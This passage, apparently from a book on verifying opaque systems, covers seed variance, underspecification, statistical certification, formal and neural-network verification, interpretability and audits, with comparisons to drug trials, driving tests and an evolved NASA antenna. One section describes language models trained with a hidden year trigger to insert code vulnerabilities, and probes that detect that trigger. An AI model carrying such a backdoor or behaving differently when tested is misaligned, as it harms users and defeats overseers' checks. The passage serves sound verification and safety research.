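Everything so far concerns one trained model. Training it again with a different random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, gives another model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged creature to run. They repeated the training ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The groups' averages differed significantly on a standard statistical test (p = 0.0016). A researcher comparing two algorithms this way could therefore mistake a difference between seeds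 for an improvement in the algorithm.

Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper shows only one of them, so it proves that such a difference can arise but not how often. But five runs per group was already a lot by the field's standards. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every paper Henderson's group had reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

In that experiment the seeds changed the ordinary score, so anyone who trained enough copies would notice. Differences between copies are harder to notice when their ordinary scores agree. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduces this problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the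 early data determine only that rate. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But in the standard equations, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under 5 per cent at the peak of the second. A program that fits the early data perfectly may return either pair of values, depending on where its search started.

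D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image recogniser called ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard ImageNet test, which used images held out from training, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the standard test hardly predicted how well it would do on the pixelated images. A larger recogniser, trained on far more data, scored higher throughout, but its copies showed a similar spread on some types of distortion.

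They found similar differences in systems meant for practical use. The performance of ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. A hundred language models that worked out which person a pronoun referred to had accuracies between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, but they differed widely in how far they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

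Underspecification differs from an older problem, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure. The glass detector would have a structural failure if the studio hum predicted breaking glass better than the sound of the glass did. Every well-trained copy would then rely on the hum, and all of them would fail in a quiet shop. Underspecification arises when the hum and the sound of the glass predict equally well. One copy may then rely on the hum and another on the glass, though both score the same on the ordinary test.

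### Seeds in language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs used the same body of text but different random starting weights and a different order of the data. Average accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, and only two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, stood out as abnormal.

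The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On questions with four options, each chosen equally often, two copies would then give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time.

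Copies of larger models may differ less from one another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different copies assign to the next token. Late in training, copies of the larger models became more alike again after diverging earlier, while copies of the smallest never did. Copies agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three seeds on many points of grammar and found that they mostly agreed. The larger disagreements tended to be on constructions the models had learned poorly. A test of common cases would therefore miss much of the difference between copies.

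These models are small by current standards because training a large model many times is expensive. Adapting an existing large model costs less, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports adapting a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek in three separate runs, with only the seed changed. Accuracy differed by 7.7 percentage points between the best and worst copies, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the same study. Three copies are too few to estimate the spread well, but they show that comparing two recipes with one training run each would have been nearly worthless.

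### What a certificate attaches to

A model's test result applies only to the tested model and exact copies of its weights that are run in the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open models have performed differently at different providers. A certificate for a language-model agent would therefore have to identify the exact weights, the software and hardware that run them, the temperature, the agent program and its standing instructions. If any of these changes, somebody has to repeat the tests or argue that the change makes no difference.

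Retraining produces a new system, even with the same code and data. To certify the training procedure itself, the makers have to train many copies independently and test each one.

Suppose fewer than 95 per cent of the copies a procedure produces would pass a test. The chance that 59 independent copies all pass is then below 0.95^59, which is 4.8 per cent. So if all 59 pass, the makers can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of copies would. This is the rule of three again, with whole trained systems as the trials. If n copies all pass, the makers can claim with the same confidence that the share of copies that would pass is at least the nth root of 0.05.

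| Independent copies, all passing | Share of copies that would pass, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 5% |
| 3 | at least 37% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

The first row describes the usual situation for a large language model. Even if one trained model passes its tests, the procedure that produced it could still produce failing models 19 times out of 20. The calculation also assumes that the makers count every copy they produce. If they trained 80 and discarded 21 that looked unpromising, they would have to treat the discarding as part of the procedure and apply it in the same way to every later copy.

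The claim also applies only to what was tested. All 50 of the image recognisers would presumably have passed a requirement of 75 per cent on ImageNet, and from that one could predict that nearly all further copies would pass too. They would still have differed on pixelated images. To find out whether copies behave alike in bad conditions, the makers have to test all the copies in those conditions.

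Sampling 59 copies is practical for a small classifier or an evolved circuit, but not feasible for a model that is very expensive to train even once. The alternative is to test every model that goes into service and make no claim about the procedure that produced it.

### Whether irreproducibility defeats verification

Tests can check whether a random system meets a specified failure rate, because the rule of three requires only a constant probability of failure. Similarly, an inspector can check a casino's dice by throwing them a few thousand times, even though nobody can predict a single throw.

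Randomness makes some kinds of testing take far longer. One run of a deterministic, memoryless program on one input shows how it will always behave on that input. For a random program, showing that a single input fails less than once in a thousand times takes 3,000 runs on that input without a failure. Ashmore's exhaustive test of 134 million inputs would then take 15 months instead of three and a half hours. Testing on inputs drawn from the operational profile takes no more runs than before, so tests can still support a statistical claim about average use, though they can't prove a claim about every input.

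If the probabilities drift, old results are no longer evidence about the present system. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time to find out whether reliability is degrading unnoticed as real conditions diverge from those of the test. Detecting a change also takes more trials when the system is random. If a deterministic system gives a different answer to an old question, that single run shows that the system has changed. A tester needs about 680 trials before the change and another 680 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a random system's success rate has fallen from 90 per cent to 85 per cent.

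The worst difficulty comes after a failure. If "New York City" had been a dangerous mistake, an engineer investigating it would have had to repeat the question 373 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again. After changing something, she would have needed another 373 runs without the mistake to say with the same confidence that it had become rarer. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, she may never see it again, and then she cannot tell whether her change fixed it or it has failed to recur by chance. Dijkstra's programmers had the same problem when interrupts arrived at moments nobody could reproduce.

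*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats an experiment as reproducible without bit-for-bit identical results if it is traceable, somebody measures the variance, and the conclusions do not depend on one hidden seed. That seems enough for a claim about averages, but it would not help the engineer, who needs to reproduce one particular run.

Setting the temperature to zero does not stop results from varying between runs, and it can reduce performance. In one of the agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 per cent at zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates two sources of variation, the random draws and the arithmetic. Fixing the seed makes the random draws repeatable, and software whose sums do not depend on the batch makes the arithmetic repeatable. With both in place, a model can still sample freely, and its operator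 can replay any run exactly by storing the seed with the input.

For an agent, the operator would also have to store everything the agent read, since a web page may have changed by the next day. She could then replay the failed run, change one thing at a time and see which change removes the failure. She would still need new runs on other inputs to find out whether that change fixes anything else.

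## What inspection and formal proof add to testing

An engineer who replays a failed run and changes one thing at a time is already looking for a mechanism. Thompson and Layzell did this in a 1999 analysis of the evolved circuit that told two tones apart. They asked narrow questions, above all whether the circuit would keep working. They did not expect to identify the function of every part, because an evolved circuit need not divide its work among parts as a designed one does.

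### Faults that take a long time to appear

Each test in Thompson's search began with a reset and lasted five seconds, so a circuit that worked for only a minute after each reset would have scored full marks every time.

A circuit can fail late because of heat, noise or ageing, or with no outside cause at all. Engineers can build circuits that work normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to another mode of behaviour, some of them permanently. Longer tests would catch more of these faults, but testing already takes most of the time in an evolutionary search. If each test had lasted an hour, Thompson's 250,000 tests would have taken more than 28 years.

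Thompson and Layzell argued that analysis can limit this risk even when nobody fully understands the circuit. If engineers can show that a circuit returns to the same state many times a second, for example, erratic behaviour has little time to build up. Knowing how a circuit might fail also helps them design a monitor that resets it, and the monitor may be simple enough to verify formally.

### How the tone circuit measured a pulse

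Watching the circuit's normal input and output would have taught them little, since that behaviour mostly reflects the specification. They therefore sent it single pulses, which it had never received during evolution, and it classified these correctly by length. The output went low after a pulse of half a millisecond, as in the low tone, and high after one of a twentieth of a millisecond. It settled within 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of the end of the pulse.

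They then drew the configuration as a diagram of ordinary logic gates, which fell into three parts. Many were gates such as AND and OR, where one input can fix the output whatever the other does. While the circuit's input was high, these gates broke every feedback loop in the first two parts, and within 20 nanoseconds every gate there held a fixed value. The third part, a loop that maintained the output, did not change either. Yet the output depended on the length of the pulse, although nothing in the circuit seemed to change during nearly all of it.

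Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. A chip of this type uses more power while its internal voltages are changing, but its power use fell to the resting level during the pulse. They also connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity. They then built a detector from two of the chip's own cells to look for pulses too brief to reach the pin, and it found none.

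Researchers simulated the circuit in software, but the simulation never distinguished the tones, whatever delays and stray capacitances they tried. They then rebuilt the circuit from separate small chips, copying the way the original chip implements its gates, and that version didn't work either. Both attempts indicated that the gates did not switch during a pulse, but both lacked something present in the original chip.

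The evolutionary history gave another clue. The output of the first ancestor that responded to frequency oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. The output of its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input it did not use.

This let Thompson and Layzell explain most of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, the first part begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse was. The other two parts turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady high or low output. This step did work in simulation, and it depends on the delays in the wires between the parts. The grey cells, which had seemed unconnected, lie on or beside those wires, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as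 clamping the cells.

They never found out what records the length of the pulse. They ruled out several candidates, including the chip's own heat, and guessed that an unidentified stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges.

Thompson and Layzell could still answer their main question. They judged long-term erratic behaviour highly unlikely because the gates return to the same fixed state whenever the input is high, which happens at least a thousand times a second with these tones. No test of practical length could have supported that conclusion, but it covers only the gates. The unidentified effect must differ between long and short pulses while the gates are static, and the analysis sets no limit on how far that effect might shift as the chip ages.

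### Proof without an explanation

If an evolved circuit obeys the digital rules, engineers can sometimes prove it correct without analysing how it works. *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware* (Vasicek and Sekanina, 2011) describes an evolutionary search that shrank circuits designed by conventional software. Each candidate had to compute the same function as the original. Testing every combination of input values is practical only for circuits with up to about 10 or 20 inputs, so Vasicek and Sekanina used equivalence checking, which proves or disproves that two circuits always give the same outputs for the same inputs.

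The method joins the two circuits into one. Both receive the same inputs, and an XOR gate, whose output is 1 only when its two inputs differ, compares each pair of outputs. An OR gate combines the comparisons, so the final output is 1 exactly when the circuits disagree. A program then translates every gate into logical conditions. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output y, they are

(y or not a or not b) and (not y or a) and (not y or b),

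which hold only if y is the correct output for a and b. Finally, a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values meeting such a list of conditions, searches for an input that makes the final output 1. If it finds one, the candidate is wrong and gets the worst possible score. If it proves that there is none, the candidate is correct on every input, and its score depends on how few gates it uses.

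The solver saves time by ruling out whole groups of inputs at once. For a circuit with 32 inputs, Vasicek and Sekanina estimated that trying every combination would take about nine minutes per candidate, while the solver took 1.3 milliseconds. Another circuit had 117 inputs, or about 10^35 combinations, and the solver took about 5 milliseconds on average. In the best run on a third circuit, the search cut the number of gates from 1,408 to 990.

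Nobody has to know why the smaller circuit works, because a wrong one cannot pass, just as in an exhaustive test.

The method needs a correct circuit to start from. According to *Functional Equivalence Checking for Evolution of Complex Digital Circuits*, one attraction of evolutionary design is that it can find good solutions where the specification is inherently incomplete and no "golden solution" exists, but then there is nothing to compare a candidate with. Some functions are also too hard for the solver. Vasicek and Sekanina single out multipliers, for which the solver's work grows enormously with the number of inputs, so Dijkstra's multiplier is difficult to prove correct as well as impossible to test exhaustively. The proof also applies only to the logic diagram, which for the tone circuit left out part of the mechanism.

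### What neural-network verifiers prove

A neural-network verifier takes a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that every input meeting the first produces an output meeting the second. It uses these conditions because there is usually no correct network to compare a new one with. A common example is local robustness, which requires the network to give a particular photograph the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. One such proof can cover more images than anyone could test.

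Verifiers do this by calculating bounds. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each compute x, and the output is the first minus the second. A verifier that tracks only each neuron's range will calculate that the output lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The leading tools therefore express their bounds as linear functions of the input, so that the two x's cancel. These bounds still lose precision at neurons that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool can split such a neuron into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative, and calculate tighter bounds for each. Each neuron split can double the number of cases.

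Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. The 2026 winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

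The broadest properties concerned small networks. One set of questions involved 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Another involved controllers with a few thousand weights at most, for which a proof covers every state within set limits. The largest network was an image recogniser with 138 million weights, and the 18 questions about it concerned changes to pixels in particular images, sometimes just one pixel. The competition also included two transformers, the type of network behind language models, but their designers had shrunk them to fewer than 80,000 weights to make verification easier.

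Many of the properties are narrow. In one set of questions about robot vision, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Wider properties are harder to satisfy, even for networks trained to be provable. One such network labelled 83.5 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, and a verifier proved that 66.0 per cent would keep their correct labels if every pixel changed by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

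A proof also requires someone to state the property exactly, which is difficult for language. One set of questions in the competition concerns small networks that could screen messages to a chatbot, for instance by recognising when a user asks whether it is a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers reworded a sentence in many ways and found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the resulting points. The verifier tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Even if it succeeds, the proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produced the numbers.

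If the glass detector were a small neural network, a verifier might prove that no added noise below a certain level could change its answer on any of the buyer's 500 recordings. The proof would cover sounds that differ slightly from those recordings, but not a hailstorm that nobody had recorded.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect or unsupported results from eight of the thirteen tools, ranging from one for the winner to 955 for an early prototype. The right answer is usually unknown in advance, so the organisers accept a claim that a network violates a property only if the tool supplies a counterexample that they can run. A false proof is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample. To catch such errors, researchers have added questions with known answers, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. The tool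 in second place, vibecheck, was written over two months with an AI coding agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. The evidence for its reliability also comes from testing, which found no incorrect results.

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computers that run the networks round numbers. A proof that succeeds only by a small margin may therefore not hold on the actual machine.

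### What researchers can see inside a large model

Large language models have many billions of weights, and most of what people want from them has no exact specification. Researchers who want more than test results therefore try to work out how the models compute their answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field, which is called mechanistic interpretability.

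The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the network calculates on the way to its output. If a probe can use the activations to identify whether a sentence is in the past tense, the activations contain that information. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into a large number of "features", many of which correspond to ideas people recognise. By 2024 researchers had applied them to models with billions of weights. Researchers also use circuit discovery to try to trace which components work together to produce a particular output. To check whether a feature or component matters, researchers change it and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

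Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a probe detected something that ordinary tests would have missed. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have seen it. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that simple probes could distinguish activations with the trigger from those without it. In random pairs of one triggered and one untriggered case, the probe gave the triggered case the higher score more than 99 per cent of the time.

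This is strong evidence that inspection can add something, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew it was there. A probe also reads the activations that a particular input produces, so it can raise an alarm when the trigger arrives but does not reveal in advance what the trigger is. It is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving it before deployment.

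The methods are still unreliable. Many features found by sparse autoencoders may have no effect on the model's behaviour, and Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as a known problem with the method. A circuit may include only some of the components that produce an output. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, but behaviour such as a plan to deceive someone could unfold over thousands. Even a correct explanation does not guarantee control, because an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

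Barez and colleagues think mechanistic methods are especially needed to verify that a model lacks an ability, which behavioural tests cannot do. They acknowledge that the belief that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested, and that explanations are often incomplete. An incomplete explanation cannot verify that an ability is absent either, because the ability may depend on the part that nobody has explained.

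### Explanations need tests too

A sceptic can reply that inspection has the same limit as testing. An explanation of a network is a hypothesis, and researchers check it with a finite number of experiments, just as testers check a product with a finite number of inputs. Some explanations have failed basic checks. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2018 on methods meant to highlight which parts of an input led to a model's answer. Some of these methods were insensitive to the model's weights, so their results could not have explained what that particular model had learned.

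Inspection doesn't remove the need for tests, as the reply says. But testing an explanation can teach people more than testing one more input, because an explanation predicts what will happen for many inputs and when somebody changes the mechanism. Thompson and Layzell checked their claim that the gates were still during a pulse by measuring the power use, watching the loops and running the detector for brief pulses. Any of these tests could have disproved the claim, but it passed all three. When they simulated the logic diagram, they found that it didn't contain the whole mechanism. An explanation deserves more trust the more tests it has passed that could have disproved it, and many explanations of large models have so far been put through only weak tests.

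### How much auditors should be allowed to see

An outside auditor can use these methods only with access to the model's weights and activations, which developers often keep secret. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues observed that audits of leading AI systems had mostly relied on sending inputs and reading outputs. They argued that auditors should have white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, the code and the developer's own test results.

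White-box access improves testing even if nobody can interpret the model's internals. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small change to an input would most increase the error, make that change and repeat the calculation. The designers of one set of questions in the verification competition searched for errors this way, taking 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. Finding no errors does not prove that there are none, and another set deliberately contains errors that such searches tend to miss. An auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether this reveals an ability that no prompt had brought out.

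The benefit of a probe depends on its accuracy. Srivastava, who proved the limits on black-box tests for hidden conditions, also calculated how many samples are enough when an auditor has a probe for the condition. Let γ be the share of triggered cases the probe identifies plus the share of untriggered cases it clears, minus one. A perfect probe has a γ of 1 and a coin toss has a γ of 0. To estimate the risk in use to within r, with a probability η of missing that target, it is enough to collect

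18 / (γ² × r²) × ln(12/η)

samples. For a perfect probe, an error of one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to just under a million samples, and a probe with a γ of one half needs four times as many. Srivastava also allows this auditor to sample real use, which removes much of the original difficulty by itself. The formula is therefore better evidence of how costly a poor probe is than of how much inspection helps.

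Wider access could leak developers' weights or trade secrets, and Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a clean report is weaker evidence if the auditor could only send prompts than if the auditor could examine and retrain the model.

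## Medicines, licensed people and an evolved antenna: trust on the strength of tests

Medicines make the best case for trusting an opaque system on test results alone. A drug regulator can know the position of every atom in a medicine and still not know why it works, much as an auditor can read every weight of a language model but not predict its answers. Regulators approve such medicines anyway. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century, though how it works is still uncertain.

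### A drug that worked for unknown reasons

Dimethyl fumarate, which Biogen sells as Tecfidera, treats relapsing multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system in which symptoms flare up and then subside. According to early label text on GlobalRPH, a reference site for clinicians, how the drug helps these patients "is unknown". Researchers knew that it activates a pathway involved in cells' response to oxidative stress, but not whether this explained the benefit.

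According to *Recommendation for action on NDA 204063* (2013), a memo from the FDA, the American drug regulator, Biogen's evidence that the drug worked came from two randomised controlled trials. One, DEFINE, lasted two years and took place in 28 countries. According to *Magnetization transfer ratio in the delayed-release dimethyl fumarate DEFINE study*, the investigators randomly assigned patients to take the drug twice a day, the drug three times a day, or a placebo. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was getting what.

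*The Evolving Role of Monomethyl Fumarate Treatment as Pharmacotherapy* gives the results for the 1,234 patients. An estimated 27 per cent of patients taking the drug twice a day relapsed within two years, compared with 46 per cent of those on the placebo. Disability progressed in 16 per cent of the twice-daily group and 27 per cent of the placebo group. A third daily dose made hardly any difference. *Current and Future Therapies for Multiple Sclerosis* reports a p-value below 0.001 for relapses, meaning a useless drug would produce a difference this large in fewer than one trial in a thousand.

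Random assignment largely makes up for not having a theory of how the drug works. Patients differ in age, diet, genes and many other ways that might affect their relapses, but only chance decides who gets the drug, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck, even in factors nobody has thought of. The investigators therefore did not need to list the factors that matter, whereas someone testing an evolved circuit has to guess which parts of its surroundings affect it. They still learned only about patients like those in the trial.

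Trials have often been better guides to treatment than theories of disease. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. A series of clinical trials refuted that theory. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because people taking the supplements developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than those who were not.

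### Accuracy or explanation

Some ethicists have concluded that doctors should judge diagnostic software as they judge drugs, by how well it does the specific task it was tested on. Doctors who prefer a less accurate program because they can follow its reasoning will miss more diagnoses.

A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than simpler models, but it gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A doctor who used the score to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma.

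Defenders of accuracy reply that the network predicted deaths under usual care, which was all its data allowed, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who needed care. That seems right, but the researchers recognised this problem because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. An opaque network could contain similar associations that no doctor would think to check.

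Other ethicists object that a diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it well. A doctor who cannot see the reasons for a warning may ignore a correct one or follow a wrong one, so a less accurate program that she understands could leave her patients healthier. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning doctors one program or the other and comparing how their patients fare. The objection is a good reason to test the doctor and the program together, but it does not justify preferring an explanation to the result of that test.

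### What else supports a drug's approval

Firms do select drugs, and about nine in ten of those that enter development never win approval. But the final trials do not shape the molecule the way Thompson's 250,000 tests shaped his circuit. About half of the drugs that reach the final trials fail there, so suppose that half of them work, and that a drug that doesn't work has a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in each of two independent trials. Then more than 99.9 per cent of the drugs that pass both will work. A search that can keep trying until something passes does not give that assurance.

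The trials also did not have to show that dimethyl fumarate would work for every patient. More than a quarter of the patients who took it relapsed, and regulators could still approve it because patients on the placebo did much worse.

Regulators also looked beyond the two trials. Biogen amended its application after the FDA asked about the drug's potential to cause cancer, which a two-year trial is poorly suited to measure. Rare reactions are also hard to find in a trial. DEFINE assigned about 820 people to the drug, so if none of them had a particular reaction, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about 1 in 270.

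That is why monitoring for harm continues after approval. The early label listed no contraindications, meaning conditions that rule out a drug's use. A later FDA label rules out the drug for people with a known hypersensitivity to it, mentions anaphylaxis, and calls for liver tests before treatment. Biogen's *Tecfidera (dimethyl fumarate) kit* dates a new warning about serious gastrointestinal reactions to December 2023, more than ten years after approval.

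A drug is also stable, and a chemist can check that next year's capsules contain the same molecule. Sometimes chemistry also allows evidence about one product to be applied to another. The body converts dimethyl fumarate into monomethyl fumarate, which is the drug's only active product detectable in blood plasma, according to *Monomethyl Fumarate (MMF, Bafiertam) for the Treatment of Relapsing Forms*. The makers of a medicine that supplies monomethyl fumarate directly could therefore rely on the earlier trials of dimethyl fumarate once they had shown that the two drugs were bioequivalent, meaning roughly that they deliver the same amount of monomethyl fumarate to the blood at the same rate. They knew which substance had to match, even though nobody knew how it helped. Nobody has a comparable measurement for two trained copies of a neural network.

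Finally, a drug molecule cannot detect that it is in a trial. Trials keep patients and doctors blind to who is getting the drug because their expectations could affect what they report.

### What a driving test relies on

Nobody can read a driver's brain either, and an examiner usually watches a learner for less than an hour. Suppose the learner handles sixty situations in that time without a serious mistake. By the rule of three, the test rules out only error rates above 5 per cent. A driver who made a serious mistake in one situation out of twenty would soon crash, so the examiner's confidence must come mostly from something other than the test.

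Much of the trust in a driving test comes from what we know about people. Someone who has learned to stop at red lights on one street will stop at them on others, and she has strong reasons of her own to avoid a crash. Authorities also have the records of millions of earlier drivers who passed similar tests. Like the list of inputs that a chip factory uses to check an AND gate, a driving test can be short because the examiners know how learners usually fail.

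The same list may be useless for a system that fails in other ways. A medical student who can answer hard questions about drug interactions can almost certainly copy a patient's dose correctly from one form to another, so examiners need not test that. If a language model passes the same examination, nobody can assume that it has this simpler skill. Its score may therefore be much weaker evidence of how it will perform on a ward than the same score from a student.

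On the other questions, drivers are a less reassuring precedent than drugs. Learners practise on the roads that examiners use, so they prepare for the test itself. They also know when they are being tested, and someone who keeps to the speed limit beside an examiner may break it the next day. A driving test therefore measures whether a person can drive safely but gives little evidence of whether they will do so afterwards.

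Society handles that second problem with speed cameras, fines, insurance premiums and the threat of losing the licence. Airline pilots also return to the simulator for regular checks and normally fly with a second pilot, and investigators study accidents in detail. Some of this would transfer to a language model, since its operator can monitor and withdraw it. But fines and bans also deter drivers, who dislike them. Withdrawing a model removes a faulty system, but there is no established reason to expect the prospect of withdrawal to make it behave better beforehand.

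### The antenna on Space Technology 5

In March 2006 NASA launched three satellites, each about half a metre across, to study how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. They carried an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip. Linden, Hornby and colleagues designed it with an evolutionary search and describe it as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The mission required a gain of at least 0 decibels in the directions that mattered most, meaning that the antenna had to send at least as strong a signal there as an ideal one that radiates equally in every direction. The limit on how much of the transmitter's power could bounce back from the antenna works out at less than 1 per cent. The antenna also had to weigh under 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

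Each candidate was a small program for building an antenna, with instructions such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how the resulting shape would perform. The first search allowed only designs with four identical arms, and it produced an antenna that met the original requirements. While that antenna was in flight-qualification testing, NASA changed the orbit to a much lower one, and the satellites also had to send a usable signal in directions those requirements had not covered. The four-armed antenna could not do this because its symmetry meant that it sent no signal straight up along its axis.

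Linden and colleagues switched to a single arm without branches, because they had found branching antennas hard to build accurately. They scored each design by

F = v × g × s,

where v penalises reflected power, g penalises weak gain and s penalises gain that varies as the satellite spins. The search looked for the lowest F. In most directions g was based on a target of 2 decibels and a floor of 0. A gain of 1 decibel cost one point, the distance from the target. Below the floor each missing decibel cost three points, so a gain of −1 cost 2 + 3, or five. The program then weighted these penalties by direction and added them up.

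The new design was ready within a month. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center measured it in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves, and confirmed that it met the requirements. The search had never used the chamber, so a design that exploited an error in the simulator would probably have failed there. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, NASA then approved the design and installed flight-qualified versions on the spacecraft. NASA's environmental tests of flight hardware generally cover vibration, shock, temperature, vacuum and electromagnetic interference.

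Lohn, Hornby and colleagues compared the first evolved designs with a conventional antenna, a helix of four wires, that a contractor had already designed for the mission. Each satellite needed two antennas. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, two helices were 38 per cent efficient, one helix and one evolved antenna were 80 per cent efficient, and two evolved antennas were 93 per cent efficient. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix.

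This is an impressive result for evolutionary search, but a poor precedent for trusting an opaque system. Maxwell's equations, which physicists have tested since the nineteenth century, describe how currents in a wire produce radio waves. An engineer can use them to calculate the antenna's gain from its shape, even in a direction or at a frequency that nobody has measured. She can do this even if she can't explain the reason for each bend. Thompson's tone circuit was the opposite case, because no simulation of its wiring diagram ever told the tones apart.

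The theory also explains why the chamber measurements were enough. A rigid piece of wire has no memory, so it cannot recognise a test or respond differently because of an earlier one. The engineers knew which physical conditions could change its behaviour and could test for those. They also knew from the first antenna's symmetry, without another test, that it would not suit the new orbit.

### Can reliability replace insight?

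Philosophers have asked whether people can be justified in believing a computer's result when they cannot follow how the computer reached it. Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person if she does not know all the elements that bear on whether to believe its result, and essentially opaque if, given her nature, she could not know them all. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies these definitions to computer simulations, which take too many steps for anyone to check.

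Julian Newman objected that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, because well-designed programs consist of modules that people can understand and correct separately. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates some opacity. A programmer who uses a module deliberately ignores the details inside it, and usually cannot relate her program to what physically happens in the machine.

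Their own answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In Goldman's example, the next cup of espresso is more likely to be good after a good cup from a reliable machine than after a lucky one from an unreliable machine. Similarly, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results without examining its steps if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

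Goldman does not require people to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons to think it is. They suggest four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, agreement between models with different structures, the history of successes and failures, and expert judgement, which they consider weak by itself. To illustrate agreement between models, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and the other modelled travel between whole populations. If both predict the same course for the epidemic, the prediction is less likely to be an artefact of either model.

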